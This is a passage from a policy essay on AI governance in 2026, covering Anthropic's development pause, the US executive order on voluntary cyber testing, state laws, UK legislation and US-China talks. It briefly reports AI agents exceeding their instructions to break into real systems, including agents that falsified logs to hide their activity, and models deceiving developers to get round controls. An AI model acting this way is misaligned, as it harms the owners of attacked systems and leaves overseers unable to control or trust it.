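Trump refused, calling the fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Leavy (2026) agreed with the president's instinct in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Vance's suspicion of incumbents who ask for rules fits Amodei too, since Anthropic was a leading AI company and was preparing to go public. But a company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to delay its own work first.

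In November Amodei announced such a delay. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It also imposed a 14-day ban on using any new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

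This counts against the strictest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which no company can slow down on its own. But six weeks is only about a fifth of the average gap with China, and Amodei called it "very substantial" for a race this close. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. One company's restraint may therefore make its own models safer without slowing the race.

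Despite Trump's refusal, his officials did sometimes delay American companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the June restrictions on Anthropic took two of its models offline for several weeks, and that OpenAI then had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities similar. The administration was evidently willing to lose a few weeks of the race when it thought people could misuse a model dangerously. It has not explained why it is less willing to delay models that might escape human control.

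Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. He said that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Democratic congressman Greg Casar replied that the country should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei and Clayton both think coming second is dangerous, but they disagree about how much of its lead America can safely give up.

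### Evidence that would count

Anthropic's delay will test the claim that China's speed depends on America's, if other American companies follow it. The attempt to stop distillation will also test it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data that copiers obtain by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If Chinese models stay about seven months behind despite losing most of that data, Trump is right that they would soon overtake a slower America. If they fall further back, America would lose less of its lead by slowing down than he thinks.

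The British institute could also check whether rivals would be less careful by repeating its July tests, with proper containment, on the best Chinese agents. If the Chinese agents deceived people or attacked outsiders far more often than equally skilled American ones, the case for staying ahead would be stronger. Similar rates would weaken it, because the danger would then come more from the technology than from who owns it.

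The claim that competition erodes caution needs evidence from inside the companies, ideally records of tests they shortened or postponed after a rival's launch. Amodei and the signatories of the letter are in a position to know, but their warnings are testimony, and no outsider has yet published such records for the whole industry. If embedded evaluators found that safety reviews took as long as usual in the weeks after a competitor's release, that would cast serious doubt on the central assumption of the race model.

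Even a reader inclined to trust the administration has reason to ask what it intends to do with its lead. In the race model, a lead makes catastrophe less likely because the leader uses it to take precautions that a closer contest would not allow. Clayton says that America must "lead and lead responsibly", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, but his argument does not explain how the lead would be used for such precautions. His task force has 120 days to report on the risks, and the report could fill that gap by naming findings that would justify a delay and specifying how many months of the lead the government would give up for them.

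## Are voluntary tests enough, or is law needed?

Clayton's task force may recommend giving up part of the American lead to take precautions, but no federal law would oblige a company to follow that advice. Britain has no such law either. In both countries, a developer decides whether to let government testers examine a frontier model and, after hearing their findings, whether to release it.

US and UK officials chose voluntary testing in 2025. The AI Action Plan consisted of recommendations that companies could ignore, Lutnick told CAISI to work through voluntary agreements, and Peter Kyle gave the British institute new subjects to study but no power to make companies hand over models. Companies received advice from people with security clearances and avoided regulation, while the governments got early access to new models without passing a law that might deter investors. Neither government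 had decided what to do if it saw a model it did not want released.

### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

In spring 2026, the cyber-attack skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed American officials and forced them to consider whether voluntary tests were enough. The British institute had tested those skills without finding an upper limit. The White House drafted an order on testing such models, but Trump declined to sign it on 21 May. On 2 June he signed a pared-down version, Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

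The part that matters to developers works in four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies build a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber attacks, and fix a threshold. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would cross the threshold.
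3. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. Government and developer together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The period in the third step ends when the model is released to trusted partners, who would presumably have it before the public does. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer two days and still be taking part.

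Trump ruled out anything stronger than voluntary testing, writing that nothing in that section of his order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises technology companies, called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. It was the first by the White House, but CAISI, another part of the government, had already tested unreleased models by then.

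Much of the rest concerns defence. Trump told agencies to protect their own networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He therefore treated these models as both a danger and a means of defence. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate how they search for software flaws and which ones they fix first. An incident on 22 October showed the need for this. Governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced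 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers.

A White House official quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* said the testing framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August. The White House has not published the framework and has declined to give the key documents to a group that sued for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which companies have signed up, on what terms, or whether any model has crossed the threshold.

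### A test for hacking only

Biden's order of 2023 and Trump's of 2026 both dealt with dangerous models before their release, but they asked for different things.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Trump's order, since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | None |
| What the government receives | Training plans and the company's own test results | The model itself, if the company agrees |
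| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyber attacks, evasion of human control | Cyber attacks |
| Threshold | Public: 10^26 operations in training | Classified: a score on cyber tests |
| How a president can end it | By signature | By signature |

Trump's newer order is better than Biden's in that officials can run their own tests instead of relying on a company's account of its own. A threshold based on what a model can do is also more sensible than one based on the computing power used to train it, which is only an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is.

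However, the framework covers a far smaller range of dangers. A model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, or that hides its conduct from its overseers, would stay below the threshold unless it was unusually good at hacking. The NSA's tests also measure whether a model can hack, not whether it would do so without being told to. Agents had done this to real companies only weeks before officials finished the framework.

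Supporters can answer that the order added to existing tests without replacing any. CAISI's agreements with developers still cover biological and chemical weapons. Hacking was also the ability that had improved most alarmingly that spring, and an order covering every hazard might have failed, as the May draft did. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on national security agencies' use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", so the administration does address loss of control there.

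Even so, under the order only a cyber score makes a model "covered" and brings in the NSA, the Treasury and the White House. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, need only be consulted. A worrying biology result triggers no procedure. The order therefore revived pre-release testing for cyber risks, at a high level of government, and left other hazards to the 2025 agreements and the goodwill of the companies that signed them.

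### The NSA as setter and judge

The NSA's director decides where the threshold lies and whether a model has crossed it. Mingyan Liu objects to this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), because outside experts cannot catch mistakes, which leaves only the people who wrote the tests to notice them. If the tests are too hard, a dangerous model passes as ordinary, and if they are too easy, the agency wastes time on harmless models.

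The agency also spies on foreign communications, so a model that is good at breaking into networks is useful to it as well as dangerous. Liu does not stress this interest, which need not corrupt the agency's judgement but is a reason to want a second opinion.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models. These are non-profit bodies such as MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already do cyber and AI work for the agencies involved, have secure buildings and cleared staff, and take no money from the developers. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use. This would add time, though Liu thinks the delay would be manageable. The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government, since the Defense Department provides much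 of their funding.

Liu also worries about how trusted partners are chosen, because the government has published no criteria. A bank with early access to a powerful model can find and repair its own weaknesses while its competitors wait, so being chosen is worth money. Ropes & Gray warned of a "tiered system" in which some companies regularly get the best models first. Liu wants NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

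Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which skills the NSA fears most. Those reasons don't justify hiding how a hospital qualifies as a trusted partner or how many models the agency has designated. Secrecy also causes diplomatic problems. Ropes & Gray pointed out that a foreign developer might get into trouble at home for handing its model to an American intelligence agency.

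The firm also predicted that the voluntary framework would become an expectation, as companies that joined put pressure on those that stayed out. The government acted before that could happen. Within weeks of disclaiming any power to license models, the administration made Anthropic suspend access to its newest system, and OpenAI had to postpone a release. American developers thus had a nominally voluntary framework and a government prepared to stop them, and no published rule explained how the two were related. The Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers consider how this affects companies' willingness to cooperate. A developer that shares a model also gives officials evidence they could use to block it.

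### An accord, a Force and a team of prosecutors

After the summer's incidents with AI agents, Trump created more bodies and secured more promises but imposed no legal duties. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which the companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for the risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press wrote that it would let companies "effectively self-police" (carried by Fortune as *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). Biden also began with voluntary promises from company chiefs, in July 2023, but he added compulsory reporting three months later.

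An outside audit is better than a company's word, but American accounting shows the limits of auditors whom companies choose and pay. After Enron's auditors failed to stop the energy company's fraud, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms and punish bad ones. The accord has no equivalent, although Clayton should know this history well because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board.

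Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, followed on 4 October. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Mint's opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes the task force's duty to plan for "SI-enabled threats" and calls the remit a fine starting place. But the Wall Street Journal appears to have described another aim, judging by the headline of AFP's account in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The task force has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities.

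The Force cannot compel anybody, but Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can sue companies that deceive consumers. It has long used that power against firms that broke their own privacy promises. If a developer falsely told the public that an outside auditor had checked its safety controls, the FTC would have a case. The accord could become partly enforceable this way, though nobody in the administration has proposed it.

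The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force targets foreign governments, international crime groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud. The department set it up in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate investigations, recommend priorities, write guidance for prosecutors and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Todd Blanche, the attorney general, wants to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors", as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports.

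Executive Order 14409 had already directed prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who hack with AI, including those who use agents. This covers misuse well but fits the summer's incidents poorly, because the main federal hacking law punishes someone who *intentionally* enters a computer without authorisation. When an agent goes beyond its instructions, its operators may not have intended any unauthorised access.

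American companies have no federal duty to let anyone test their AI models, but Trump has been more willing to regulate what those models are called. He announced that the SEC would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The commission gave no details, and a binding rule might infringe the companies' freedom of speech.

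### What the states require

Several states have filled part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

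California requires companies to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls. The duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Binding law in California, where most of the leading laboratories are, therefore covers loss of control as well as hacking. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Neither state requires companies to let officials test their models.

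Other state laws deal with harms that the US and UK governments set aside in 2025. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that discriminates against workers or applicants. Rules on automated decisions take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027.

Republicans in Washington have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump instead ordered agencies to challenge the laws, and in January 2026 the Justice Department formed a task force to do so, which a newer task force has since absorbed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard.

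The argument for one national standard has some force. A frontier model is the same product in every state, start-ups should not have to comply with fifty sets of rules, and catastrophic risks are a national matter. But replacing state laws with voluntary tests would remove the only binding duties American developers now have. The proposal is easier to support if it includes federal rules strict enough to replace those laws.

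### Congress after the midterms

Pre-emption by Congress became much less likely on 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers. The Associated Press counted at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that had changed hands, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. Among the proposals waiting for the new Congress are:

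- a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, with enforceable standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and compulsory reporting of incidents;
- the CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, which would make developers liable when an AI system does harm by conduct that would be unlawful in a person;
- the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which have supporters in both parties.

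Trahan's idea would close the gap that prosecutors face, because a victim would not have to prove that anyone meant for the agent to break in.

Other Democrats want to go further. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed favours an independent agency modelled on the one that approves medicines, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Some Republicans may support stronger oversight too, and Senator Josh Hawley has introduced his own liability bill. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI.

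None of this makes a law likely soon. Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) stresses in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. According to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, shortly after the election Democrats had at least 54 Senate seats, with two undecided, and 252 House seats, with 25 undecided. Even if they won every undecided race, they would have 56 senators, short of the 60 votes most bills need, and 277 representatives, short of the 290 needed to override a veto. Democrats also disagree about licensing, liability and taxes.

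On its own, the new majority can only investigate. From January it can call hearings, demand documents and summon executives. Before the election, House Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

Congress could also try to give CAISI a legal basis, since the center now exists at the commerce secretary's discretion. In 2024 a Senate committee approved Cantwell's bill to write the institute into law, and a House committee approved Obernolte's version under another name, but neither became law. A statute could specify what CAISI tests and what it must publish. Cantwell's new principles would give the center's parent agency the power to set standards, and a bill to carry them out would have to settle who does the testing. Because members of both parties have backed the center, this may be among the more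 achievable reforms.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour came to power in 2024 promising to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it never introduced the bill. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that even the consultation was rumoured to be delayed until the new year. Ministers had described the bill as about "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

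Ministers' stated alternative is to rely on existing regulators. According to Computer Weekly, at least 13 of them have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it. In February 2026 the equality, data protection and communications regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this arrangement risked falling behind without better coordination and more resources. The committee of MPs and peers had begun an inquiry, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, into what law might be needed. It also questioned Google, Microsoft, Meta and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 14 September it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

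The committee wanted a different law from the one Labour had promised. As a human rights committee, it was concerned with people such as applicants rejected by software, while Labour's manifesto was aimed at a handful of AI laboratories. Ministers had not chosen between the two. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

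On 12 October Narayan turned to a third option, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that ministers would amend it to deal with AI-powered attacks and loss of control. But the Cabinet Office, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), said only that the government would "explore strengthening" parts of the bill and consider how companies might report serious incidents and near misses. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute found no new power, no timetable and no duty on developers in the plans.

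Events so far have supported the institute's view. When Andy Burnham promised on 30 November to pass the bill, the only amendment Downing Street mentioned would commit ministers to review whether the bill should cover government services. Downing Street said the bill applies to hospitals, energy and water companies, data centres and IT providers. If a laboratory's AI agent attacked a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack within 24 hours, but the laboratory would have no duty to report it.

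Burnham accepted that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He told MPs that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should check their work, perhaps from inside the laboratories. But he presented these as principles for an international agreement. The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows why that may not satisfy Parliament. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would cooperate. Burnham replied that some of them had told him intervention was needed.

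Two days later Narayan advised the public to open a second bank account in case of attacks, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* The advice may be sound, but it leaves the precautions to customers.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

Willing companies give testers more than reluctant ones would. Developers have even provided CAISI with models that had their safeguards removed. A company that tested just because a statute required it might provide only the model version, testing time and documents that its lawyers thought sufficient. Much of what the British institute knows about frontier models also comes from voluntary cooperation.

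The science is also moving too fast for legislators. The British institute's cyber tests have changed so much since 2024 that a test written into law then would be useless now. A law requiring companies to pass a test could lead people to trust certified models too much, since tests of behaviour cannot rule out that a model has a hidden aim.

Britain has another reason to be cautious about legislating. The leading laboratories are mostly American, and in September the White House persuaded two of them to keep new models from the British institute for a time. The British government could make access for the institute a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then delay its launch there, and the US government might object. By October the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, without a new law. Carla Baker of the security company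 Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that resilience did not require "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness".

Finally, voluntary bodies survive. The American institute outlasted a hostile change of government partly because it regulated nobody.

### The case for a law

The companies that most need testing may decline it. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the ways Executive Order 14409 could leave gaps, along with too narrow a threshold and too short a review. All the leading American developers cooperate today, but a newcomer short of money or a market leader with a disappointing result would have good reason to skip a voluntary test.

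A law would also reduce the disadvantage of being careful. Competing laboratories are afraid to delay alone, and Anthropic's six-week pause set it back but not Google. If every developer had to allow the same time for testing, none would fall behind a domestic rival by doing so. The administration argues that Chinese companies would gain instead. That is a serious objection to a long delay but a much weaker one to requiring developers to report incidents or grant access, which need not slow anyone down.

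Late reporting is the best documented failure of the voluntary system. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website took months to come to light. The rules now in force or on offer differ considerably:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
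| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Yes |
| Request by House Democrats | Five frontier companies | 48 hours | No |
| British cyber bill | Essential services, data centres, IT providers | 24 hours for serious attacks | If passed |

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does little good if the company isn't looking for incidents. Baker, who dislikes heavy regulation, argued that mandatory reporting would work only if companies also had to monitor their agents in real time. She added that everything would depend on how legislators defined an incident.

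The events of 2026 suggest that law may be needed to protect testers from governments as well as to restrain companies. The White House suppressed CAISI's reports, moved CAISI's senior officials, interrupted British access and kept its own framework secret, without breaking any law that governed the tests. A future president could cancel Executive Order 14409 as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's order. A company that objected to losing access to its customers in June had no published standard to appeal to. A statute could require officials to publish their main findings, give reasons when they stop a release and apply the same test to every developer, which parts of the industry might welcome.

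In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because nobody enforced them until four factory inspectors began work in 1833. He concluded that protecting people takes institutions with the expertise to act as well as new laws. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and praised the AI Security Institute, which has a hundred or more technical experts. The Act of Parliament that created the mill inspectors also gave them the right to enter any mill and make its owner obey. The institute's scientists have far more expertise in their field than the inspectors had in theirs, but they have to ask companies for access.

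The stronger arguments on each side can mostly be reconciled because they address different questions. Legislators should leave the institutes to decide how to test a model and what score is safe. They are better placed to require developers to give testers access, report incidents, including deception by their own models, and publish the main results. California has shown that requiring incident reports is possible. A federal law with these requirements would still need Trump's signature. In Britain, the government has a majority and a bill already before Parliament, and the obstacle is that ministers have not decided what they want.

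## Can governments still cooperate on AI hazards?

An American or British law would not bind a developer in Shenzhen, so governments have to deal with some AI hazards together. At Bletchley, 28 countries jointly warned that AI could cause catastrophe. The British and American governments have since begun to treat the most serious hazards as national security issues, and people disagree about whether countries can still cooperate on them.

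Pessimists think the security label ends cooperation. A test of whether a model can break into a power station also reveals what the testers know about power stations, so intelligence agencies will not want foreigners to see the test. A government that says it is racing China also has little reason to help Chinese companies make their models safer. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American state broadcaster Voice of America.

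Optimists think that security gives rivals their best reason to talk. No government wants an uncontrolled AI agent in its networks, and two states can agree on that without agreeing about fairness or regulation. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of any accidental or unexplained nuclear explosion, even as they kept building missiles. Governments can also have selfish reasons to talk. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued in July that safety talks would teach Washington about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Such motives may outlast goodwill, but they also encourage each side to seek information while sharing little of its own.

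The main efforts since 2025 compare as follows:

| Effort | Severe hazards on the agenda? | Anything exchanged beyond statements? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Mainly as things to measure | Yes, testing methods |
| Britain and the United States | Yes, chiefly cyber attack | Yes, a joint test of a Chinese model |
| India summit, February 2026 | Barely | Little |
| United States and China | Yes, runaway agents, cyber attacks and military AI | Views, but no known alerts or test results |

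### A network for measurement

In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Other bodies had already dropped "safety" from their names (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*). The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (UKTN, 2025, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*).

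American membership is surprising because Lutnick had left the network out of CAISI's tasks that June and told the center to oppose other countries' burdensome rules. The United States stayed in anyway, and the group met in California. The focus on measurement probably made that easier, since a government that rejects international rules can still want to know whether two laboratories testing the same model would get the same result. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network's own account, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, says its purpose is to build trust and support "confident adoption", which is close to Kyle's economic argument in Munich.

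The network's members have done practical work together as well as issuing statements. In July 2025, when the network still had its old name, Singapore's institute led a joint exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber attacks. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. The network later met in Seoul and produced a shared guide to good practice, which UK AISI introduces in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Such a guide is most useful to a country like Kenya, which can use methods that richer members paid to develop.

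But a guide to testing whether AI models can help attackers does not give Kenya the results for any particular model. Somebody has to share those results, and no member has promised to act if they show that a model can help an attacker.

### London and Washington

Britain and the United States find it easier to share results because they have exchanged intelligence since the Second World War. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, they signed a non-binding technology memorandum that gave their AI institutes a shared mission and also covered nuclear energy and quantum computing. The United States paused work on the memorandum that December over trade disputes, but the institutes kept working together, and in July 2026 they jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.

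The institutes' published joint tests have shifted from American to Chinese models. In 2024 they examined OpenAI's o1 before its release. Allies can easily agree to test a Chinese model, because no company at home will object to an unflattering result. The test of Kimi K3 still addressed a real hazard, since the institutes found that the model could attack poorly defended businesses by itself. Publishing that finding also made it available to the model's developer, Moonshot, which could do more than either institute to strengthen the model's safeguards. Publication is the easiest way to cooperate with a rival on safety, but the Trump administration has stopped CAISI from publishing most of its findings.

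The best evidence for pessimism about cooperation is the White House's reported request in September 2026 to temporarily withhold new American models from the British institute. If a model is treated as a national security asset, even the closest ally may have to wait for access. The request only caused a delay, but Washington could make it again.

### Delhi

The summits that began at Bletchley have moved furthest from catastrophic hazards. More than eighty countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. They included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The New Delhi declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. It mentions security and trust in general terms and imposes no binding duties. Such a text is easy to sign, so the American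 signature is weak evidence of renewed cooperation on hazards.

Seth and Sankarapu trace the retreat through the names of the summits, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. They think checking for catastrophic risk before release is no longer governments' main public concern. The security emphasis cannot be the main cause, because France planned a summit about adoption before Vance spoke or Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute. India, like many poorer countries, had its own reasons to care more about access to AI than about its most extreme dangers.

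### Two accounts of one agreement

The United States and China cooperated more on AI hazards in 2026 than they had when US officials spoke of AI safety. Biden administration officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume talks.

The first session took place in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Before the leaders met that month, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyber attacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48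 (2026). The agenda therefore included hazards that don't concern either side's trade lobbies from the start.

At the end of Xi's state visit on 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The Americans called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by" November, while the Chinese called them the "AI Dialogue" and promised one "in" November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

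The US and China disagree more seriously about what the talks should lead to. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the "main channel" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

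A dispute over chips soon tested the dialogue. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, as planned. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). United Daily News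 reported that officials had set the next round for 27 November.

The optimists can therefore claim that talks on AI hazards survived a new export control. But because officials hold these talks within the trade consultations, a breakdown over tariffs could end them too. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months, to January 2027.

### Humans in command

The next day, Bessent announced the most ambitious result of the Shenzhen meeting. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act by itself in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

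VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The report also asks whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, in which case one approval could cover thousands of attacks chosen by a machine. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Meanwhile, Hegseth has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

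The promise also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic, which had asked for limits on fully autonomous weapons. By Bessent's account, Trump has now given Xi a rather similar assurance. The cases differ, because Bessent spoke only of "major" actions and a company could have enforced a contract. But if the administration means its promise to Xi, it should have little difficulty putting it in writing.

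### What an alert would require

The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers on its own, the hospital could not distinguish this from an attack by an American agency. A quick warning could prevent retaliation. Bessent gave a similar reason when he said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

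As of 17 November, no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The analysts who spoke to VOA suggested several triggers for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

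Triolo also identified the hardest condition, which is that each government must first have a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, it cannot warn others about incidents it does not know of. No US federal law creates such a system. The nuclear comparison fails here because a nuclear explosion is obvious, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The US government could warn Beijing only after the company involved had discovered the incident and chosen to report it.

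American officials would also have to admit that American models can cause such incidents. The agents that broke into real systems that summer ran on American models, but Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models".

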